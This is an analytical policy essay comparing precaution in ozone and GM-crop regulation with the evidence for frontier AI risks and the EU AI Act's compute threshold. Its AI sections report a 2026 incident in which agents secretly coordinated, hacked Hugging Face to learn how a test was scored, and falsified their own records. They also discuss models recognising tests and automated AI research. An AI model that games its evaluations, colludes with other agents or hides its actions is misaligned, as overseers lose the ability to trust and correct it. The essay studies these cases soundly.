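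American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that applied them to whole agencies, and about 35 states copied it within five years. Several later abandoned it, partly because the reviews were laborious and most agencies survived them. Under a sunset clause, a rule no longer stays in force by default. But legislators who have no new evidence by the deadline will probably fall back on their original opinions, which is why McCray and colleagues insist on research as well as an expiry date.

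### The ozone layer: tighter limits as the evidence improved

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. In their risk model, CFCs were too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere, so they would drift up until ultraviolet light split them and released chlorine. Each chlorine atom would then destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reaction leaves the atom free to react again. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

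Chemists could test the individual reactions in a laboratory, but nobody had seen the ozone layer shrink. To predict its eventual loss, scientists had to combine dozens of reactions in a computer model, and the answer changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences published these estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant:

| Year | Estimated loss |
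|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because measurements of the chemistry improved. In 1976 scientists accounted for a compound that temporarily locks up chlorine, which lowered the estimates. The next year they found that another reaction ran much faster than they had thought, which raised the estimates again. These revisions improved the model, but an official who followed only the headline figure would have seen the estimated danger more than double and then fall by about four-fifths within eight years.

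American officials acted while the estimates were still changing. In 1978 they banned CFCs in most spray cans, which accounted for about half of consumption. Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but Britain, France and Italy did little. According to Fabry and Garbasso, American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while Europe's rose by 10%. Judging by the 1984 estimates, the Europeans seemed to have been right to wait.

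In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere. The models were right about chlorine but badly wrong about where and how quickly the damage would appear. A narrow range such as 2–4% accounted for uncertainty only in the reactions the model included.

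When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, others a change in air currents or the effect of the solar cycle. No one had clearly established a worldwide decline in ozone either. The Protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Though not a full ban, the measure was sweeping because it covered a whole class of chemicals in nearly every use.

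The decisive evidence arrived within weeks, from research aircraft that flew out of southern Chile in August and September 1987. They found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine was abundant. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Scientists also calculated that chlorine would keep building up in the stratosphere even if CFC emissions were halved, so the original target was too weak.

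The signatories had prepared for this. The Protocol requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Member countries can then tighten or loosen the limits on listed chemicals. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer because each country has to ratify the amendment. McCray and colleagues cite the Protocol as an international example of planned adaptation.

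In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to end CFC consumption in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund to help pay for the change. The Protocol's limits have mostly become stricter, but the new evidence also supported stricter limits. Members have never had to respond to evidence that the danger was imaginary, so it is unclear whether they would use the revision procedure to remove the main limits as readily as they used it to tighten them.

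The delay caused lasting harm. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level until around 2066. The limits also led many firms to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 the members amended the Protocol to cut those as well.

### Genetically modified crops: an undeclared moratorium

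Europe had approved several genetically modified (GM) crops by October 1998, when approvals stopped because some member states refused to support new applications. No law imposed this moratorium. In June 1999, five states said they would keep blocking approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Britain had admitted three years earlier that people could probably catch a fatal disease from beef its ministers had called safe, so official assurances about food carried little weight.

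Opponents of GM crops worried that a new gene might make a plant toxic or cause allergies, spread to wild relatives, or kill insects other than pests. There was some evidence for the concerns about allergies and insects. In 1996 researchers found that soya beans carrying a Brazil nut gene could trigger nut allergies, and the company dropped the product before selling it. In 1999 a laboratory study reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars, but field studies two years later found that caterpillars rarely met enough of the pollen to be harmed. Both problems came from particular genes in particular plants, and scientists could test for them.

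The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. By then the EU had adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five countries had demanded, so new safety evidence played little part in the decision. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and that several member countries had acted without a proper risk assessment when they banned crops the EU had already approved. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

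A trade ruling does not necessarily change a restriction. The EU lost an earlier WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones because the ban lacked scientific evidence. Fabry and Garbasso report that the EU refused to comply and accepted American tariffs on about $100 million of goods a year.

The evidence on food safety became much stronger after the moratorium. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were worse for human health. They also found that weeds had become resistant to the herbicides used with some of the crops, a serious problem for farmers.

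Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), which advocates lighter rules, cites a scientific consensus that neither GM nor gene-edited crops pose new kinds of risk. Some scientists reject the word "consensus", and Hansen and Tickner listed GM organisms among the unresolved cases. Their category covers environmental effects as well as food. There is now strong evidence that inserting a gene does not in itself make food dangerous, but this does not prove that every future crop will be safe.

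### Opt-outs and gene editing

Better evidence did not lead most European governments to allow GM farming. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided those reasons did not contradict the EU's safety assessment. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so within months. Europe continued to import large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which would make little sense if governments thought it dangerous.

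The reasons for the opt-out rule were at least stated openly. Defenders of the restrictions often care about who owns seeds, whether shoppers can choose what they eat, and whether organic farmers can keep their fields free of GM plants. They also object to farmers becoming dependent on a few patent-holding companies. A feeding trial on rats is irrelevant to these concerns. Calling the whole policy a false positive therefore assumes that food safety was its only purpose. It is fairer to say that the health case for the restrictions weakened while the other arguments remained.

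Gene editing revived the dispute. Tools such as CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that plants edited this way fell under the GM rules of 2001, although plants with random mutations from older methods such as radiation were exempt. Breeders could therefore face a long approval process for a small, deliberate change that they would not face for many random ones.

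On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a new law by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as reported in Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). NGT stands for "new genomic techniques", the EU's name for gene editing and similar methods. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, the law divides such plants into two groups:

- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants count as conventional. Seed bags must carry a label, and a public database lists the varieties.
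- NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval, tracing and labels, and countries can ban their cultivation.

The EU's law on gene-edited plants took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the edit. Organic farmers may not use either category of NGT plant, although the unavoidable presence of NGT-1 plants does not break the rules.

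The law relaxes the rules for one class of plants and leaves most of the older system in place. Crops with genes from unrelated species still face the full GM procedure, despite decades of evidence about them. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, also point out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route.

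IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, and the seed conservation group Arche Noah opposed the law. They warned that patents could give a few companies control over Europe's plant breeding. Parliament rejected amendments that would have limited patents on seeds. IFOAM's president called the claimed benefits of gene editing "pure speculation". Seed companies and many food and farming groups supported the law.

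### Why ozone policy responded faster

Ozone data came largely from public bodies. British scientists measured Antarctic ozone from the ground, American government scientists measured it from aircraft and satellites, and any country with the equipment could check their measurements. For GM crops, the company seeking approval supplied most of the safety studies. Independent researchers could not always run their own, and in 2009, 26 American insect specialists complained that seed companies' licence terms prevented them from studying GM crops freely. In 2021 the EU began requiring publication of the studies behind new applications, but by then opponents had distrusted company data for two decades.

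Researchers could still study the harm from CFCs after production was cut, because the gases already released stayed in the air for decades. Europe's moratorium on GM crops prevented some research, because the crops' effects on European insects and weeds are hard to study without growing the crops in Europe. Much of the missing evidence came from other countries that grew them. That evidence helped to answer questions about food, but the ecological results did not always apply in Europe.

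Substitutes made it easier to tighten limits on CFCs but reduced the pressure to revise Europe's ban on GM crops. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants fairly cheaply, and large chemical companies expected to sell replacements for CFCs in refrigerators, so some of the firms best placed to resist tighter limits had a reason to accept them. European farmers already had conventional seed, so a ban on GM crops did not leave shops empty or cause an obvious crisis. Hansen and Tickner rightly say that good alternatives reduce the harm from a false positive. But good alternatives also make the mistake harder to notice, because shoppers do not miss crops that were never bred, and this leaves little pressure to correct it.

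The Montreal Protocol set a date for the next assessment and gave its members a way to act on it. Europe's moratorium on new GM crops was never official, so it had neither. Even after 2004, member states often could not reach the required majority for or against a new crop, and the Commission had to decide. Ozone negotiators also agreed on the goal, so better measurements could change their policy, but measurements could not resolve European governments' disagreement about the purpose of farming.

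The 2026 law comes closer to planned adaptation, at least on patents. The Commission must study how patents affect innovation, seed supply and competition, publish the results within a year of the law's entry into force, and propose further action if necessary. Researchers can test the fear that a few firms will control Europe's seeds, because it is a prediction about a market. But the study is due by July 2027, a year before most of the law applies, so it can show little about how the new rules affect the seed market.

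## How well the main models of frontier AI risk are evidenced

Researchers can study models of frontier AI risk one step at a time, as chemists did with the ozone layer, and have already tested or observed some of the early steps. The table covers three risk models common in arguments for restricting AI. A step counts as measured if someone has observed it directly, partly measured if the evidence is indirect or covers only some of the relevant conditions, and assumed if it rests mainly on argument.

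| Risk model | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI has knowledge that is useful in a laboratory | Measured |
| | AI helps a novice do the laboratory work | Partly measured |
| | The novice obtains the materials and completes a weapon | Assumed |
| | An attack kills many people and would have failed without AI | Assumed |
| Cyberattack | AI takes over a simulated network with no defenders | Measured |
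| | AI breaks into real, defended systems | Partly measured |
| | Attackers do severe damage before anyone can stop them | Assumed |
| Loss of control | AI systems exceed their instructions and try to hide it | Measured, but not how often |
| | AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating | Partly measured |
| | AI systems operate where nobody can shut them down | Assumed |
| | Those systems cause a catastrophe | Assumed |

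The evidence for the main models of frontier AI risk is weakest for their last steps, where most of the harm would occur. So even with good data on the early steps, the probability of a catastrophe can remain very uncertain.

### Biological weapons

Leading language models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory without any teaching. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The tasks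 represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI either seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

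Other results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the planned ones proved too weak, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

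For the core sequence alone, the pooled analysis estimates that the success rate with AI is 1.32 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The success rate without AI was 6.6%, so the interval implies a rate with AI of between about 5% and 16%. A government would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The trial may understate the danger from newer models and more skilled users. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which newer models may not do. A trained biologist could have spotted many of these mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI would help someone with experience. Participants also made limited use of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

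In other ways the work was easier for participants than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. There seems to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models, so the best evidence on this step comes from models more than a year old.

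### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack. With a larger budget, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

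The simulated network had weaknesses for the models to find, but no security staff watching for intruders and no active defensive software. The test also did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the chance that they would miss all 32 would be 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to about 1%. But attackers can run AI systems many times. Even at 6%, someone who attacked 12 similar companies would have about an even chance of getting into at least one. These detection rates are invented, and testing models against live defenders would provide real ones.

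In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. This is stronger evidence that AI can break into a working company than any simulation, although we cannot tell from one successful attack how many others would fail. The attack also does not show that AI can cause lasting damage to something like a power grid. Whether it can depends on how well the operators can isolate and repair their systems.

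### What the Hugging Face incident established

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour: two staff from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 1,000 records of what agents did and how they reasoned (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

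About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through software for installing packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and were looking for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

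Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Agents also researched how to falsify their own records. The investigators found successful falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated, though always on a small scale.

This incident is direct evidence for the first step of the loss-of-control model, because AI systems went beyond their instructions, cooperated to do so and tried to hide evidence, all without being told to. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. The agents were apparently trying to pass a test, and activity on their message board fell as many of their runs ended. The incident did not show that they could have survived outside OpenAI's computers or resisted a determined attempt to shut them down.

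The report also did not establish the cause. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Some messages were missing, and there was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

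Those answers would help show whether developers can fix the problem by correcting a few faulty tests or whether it comes from how they train models to persist at hard tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view of the incident on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She called it a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

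In one version of the loss-of-control model, AI improves too quickly for people to supervise it. AI systems would help build better ones, which would do even more of the research on the next generation. If this feedback became strong enough, years of progress could happen in months, which is known as an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability, affects further discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress keeps accelerating,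 without more staff or computing power, if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here, a is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of discovery, b is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives a figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger.

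The 15% threshold rests partly on past data suggesting that developers need about 15% more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point on the index, which is one of the better-measured inputs. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain must raise research productivity enough to produce the next 15%. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, productivity must rise by about 15% per point. If it yields more than 1%, a smaller rise is enough.

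That return to research effort is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. With those figures, the simple calculation gives a lower threshold of about 13% or 8%, respectively. The second is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent models, so progress might already be able to sustain its own acceleration if nothing else limited it. This comparison combines rough figures from different sources and cannot show that an explosion has begun. But given the quality of the data, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be very reassuring.

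The 9% figure depends largely on what people say about their own work. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of such gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose an estimate based on spending. Under their assumptions, the research gain from each point on the index equals the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. For that gain to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share, so nobody outside the companies can check how close any company is.

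Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the existing evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. If AI took over all AI research, returns stayed at the levels they cite and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

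Several things could prevent this:

- Experiments may need more computing power as models grow. If the need rises in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion.
- AI can quickly check its own work in mathematics and coding, but in fields such as biology it may have to wait for slow experiments.
- People may remain essential for some research tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks these are.
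- A large training run can take three months or more, however quickly AI designs the next model.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the last problem more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to go around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still grow faster than exponentially without meeting that condition. A government worried about losing oversight would have reason to care about this slower acceleration too, because institutions can fall behind well before growth becomes infinite.

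Agreement between the two September papers is weaker evidence than it seems, as it was with the two British lockdown models of March 2020. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham's team for how close AI is to the threshold, and they take their estimates of research returns and computing bottlenecks from studies by members of that team. AI researchers in general remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

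Chan and colleagues do not present their case as settled. They want governments to urgently obtain data from companies and to prepare ways of slowing automated research before they need them. Even strong evidence of acceleration would not establish whether faster progress would weaken human control or also speed up the safety research needed to preserve it.

### Should officials use probabilities of extinction?

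Many people who want restrictions on AI summarise the whole chain in a single number, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They examine three ways of justifying a probability:

- Insurers use the past accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened.
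- Astronomers can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
- A forecaster can rely on judgement, but judgements about AI vary enormously.

Participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 still differed widely. The median AI expert put the risk at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, was 0.38%. The estimates of a relatively worried expert and a relatively unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

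A good record on other questions cannot settle which forecasters are right about AI risk, because someone can greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally accurate except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

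Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would accept forecasts of more ordinary milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, and favour policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

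Forecasters reply that numbers, unlike vague words, make disagreements clear and allow others to check who was right about earlier developments. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but in September 2026 he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). One official could easily read "meaningful" as 1% and another as 30%.

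Uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, as a reader pointed out in reply to the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Even if officials refuse to give a number, any decision to permit or restrict AI implies a judgement about whether the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that nobody has validated these probabilities. Their rule that only the side proposing restrictions must justify its estimate is a view about legitimate government and does not follow from the statistics. Someone who thinks companies should not expose people to a possible catastrophe without their consent could place the burden of justification on developers instead.

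Others think governments can act without agreeing on a probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter (*Import AI 473*) that a paper by the research organisation RAND calls for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain. A range of estimates is enough to decide on a policy if the whole range falls on one side of the policy's break-even probability. That may be true of incident reporting, which costs little and could be worthwhile at either 0.38% or 12%. Stopping frontier development would cost far more, so people who disagree within that range could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it.

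Reducing a range to its average can also mislead. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The overall risk then has four equally likely values: 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%. The average is about 6.5%, but in three cases out of four the risk is 0.5% or less. Bates makes this point about AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and calculates that the risk of catastrophe is probably below 3%. The average is still the right figure for a government that wants to minimise expected losses. But in this example a ban based on the average would usually address a very small risk, so it is valuable to find out which case is true before the ban becomes permanent.

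### Why the data are scarce

Data on past harm will not settle the dispute. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. That estimate would reflect today's systems, whereas people mainly fear what later ones might do.

AI companies hold much of the evidence that would help test these risk models. Developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so AI could take over a large part of their research before outsiders noticed. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies should measure. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work under only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.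 But not all other companies report this measure, and it does not measure how much faster the research went.

Outside investigators also depend on companies to let them in. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research unusually wide access, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on companies' goodwill.

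Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A larger trial would give a more precise answer but take longer, so the models it tested might be even further out of date by the time the results appeared. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the same tasks with each generation of models, so that old results at least show a trend.

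Bengio and colleagues found that even a prompt test can mislead if a model recognises it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also studied the scoring system and learned to falsify records of their actions. Reassuring results are less informative if the system being tested can influence them. The attack also showed that tests of dangerous abilities can endanger outsiders, so researchers need secure places to run them.

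Companies could fill some of the gaps without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. Randomly giving teams different amounts of staff and computing power would be the best way to test whether computing power limits AI research, but it would be expensive. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a sudden supply of automated researchers would probably speed up progress much less than in the most alarming forecasts.

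## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold and postponed duties

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before anyone had run most of the trials and network tests that now inform the debate over frontier AI. Two parts of the Act impose duties on whole classes of AI without first testing the individual systems. One is a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The other is a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, with duties for whoever supplies AI for them. The threshold has not changed since 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect.

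### How a model enters the class

The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which officials can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Compute is a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that the model has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

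1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, it rejects it and the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class, apart from confidential details.

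In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects a provider that wants to leave the class to base its argument on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Such a provider therefore has a reason to run tests.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must show that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the compute, and the quality or size of the training data. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

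The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, but its consequences are fairly mild. Providers don't need a licence to train or sell a model, but they must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If the presumption is wrong, the company has paid for unnecessary tests and paperwork, though the tests have still produced data. A government can justify these duties at a much lower probability of harm than a ban would require.

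### Where 10²⁵ came from

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Google's new Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold was just below the leading models of the time.

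The threshold is based on a risk model in which more compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The first claim was well supported, because models trained with more compute generally scored higher on benchmarks. The second was supported mainly by argument, and the Commission gave no probability of harm for models above or below the threshold in its explanation.

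Epoch's list of models above the threshold, as of mid-2025, has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below it, but Epoch cannot confidently rule them out. Only nine of the 33 compute estimates are high-precision, and ten are speculative. The list is also broader than the legal class, since it includes a Meta model that was still in training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. By then, a threshold meant for the products of a handful of companies would cover many models well behind the frontier.

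### Compute as a proxy for risk

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods were allowing small models to outperform much larger ones. Developers could also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker thought fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, and preferred thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures.

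Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while accepting that it is a crude proxy. They wanted regulators to use it first to select models for closer examination, and then to decide which safeguards a model needs based on other evidence. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can in principle verify it. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs.

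Models released since then support parts of both arguments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the threshold, whereas Epoch thinks o1 was probably above it. The threshold thus seems to have excluded a model about as capable as one it covered, as Hooker had warned. But nobody has shown that models at o1's level are dangerous, so R1 is stronger evidence against compute as a measure of capability than as a measure of risk.

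The threshold also groups very different models. GPT-4o was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude Opus 4.6 is almost certainly in the same legal class, since Epoch's speculative estimate for an earlier model in the series, Claude Opus 4, is 1.5 × 10²⁶. Yet Opus 4.6 got almost six times as far as GPT-4o in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. It got further still when given more compute during the attack, although its training compute had not changed.

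Heim and Koessler's filter works better for the models that caused most concern in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first to finish the simulated attack, is a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the model's hacking ability seems to come from a broader ability to understand and modify software. A filter based on general capability can catch a specific danger like this before anyone has thought to test for it.

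Developers can measure a model's training compute more easily than outsiders can. When companies disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. Tested on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. The Commission therefore depends on developers to notify it honestly, or on its power to demand documents.

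A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so equally capable models would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep using more compute, so the threshold covers more models that are far behind the best.

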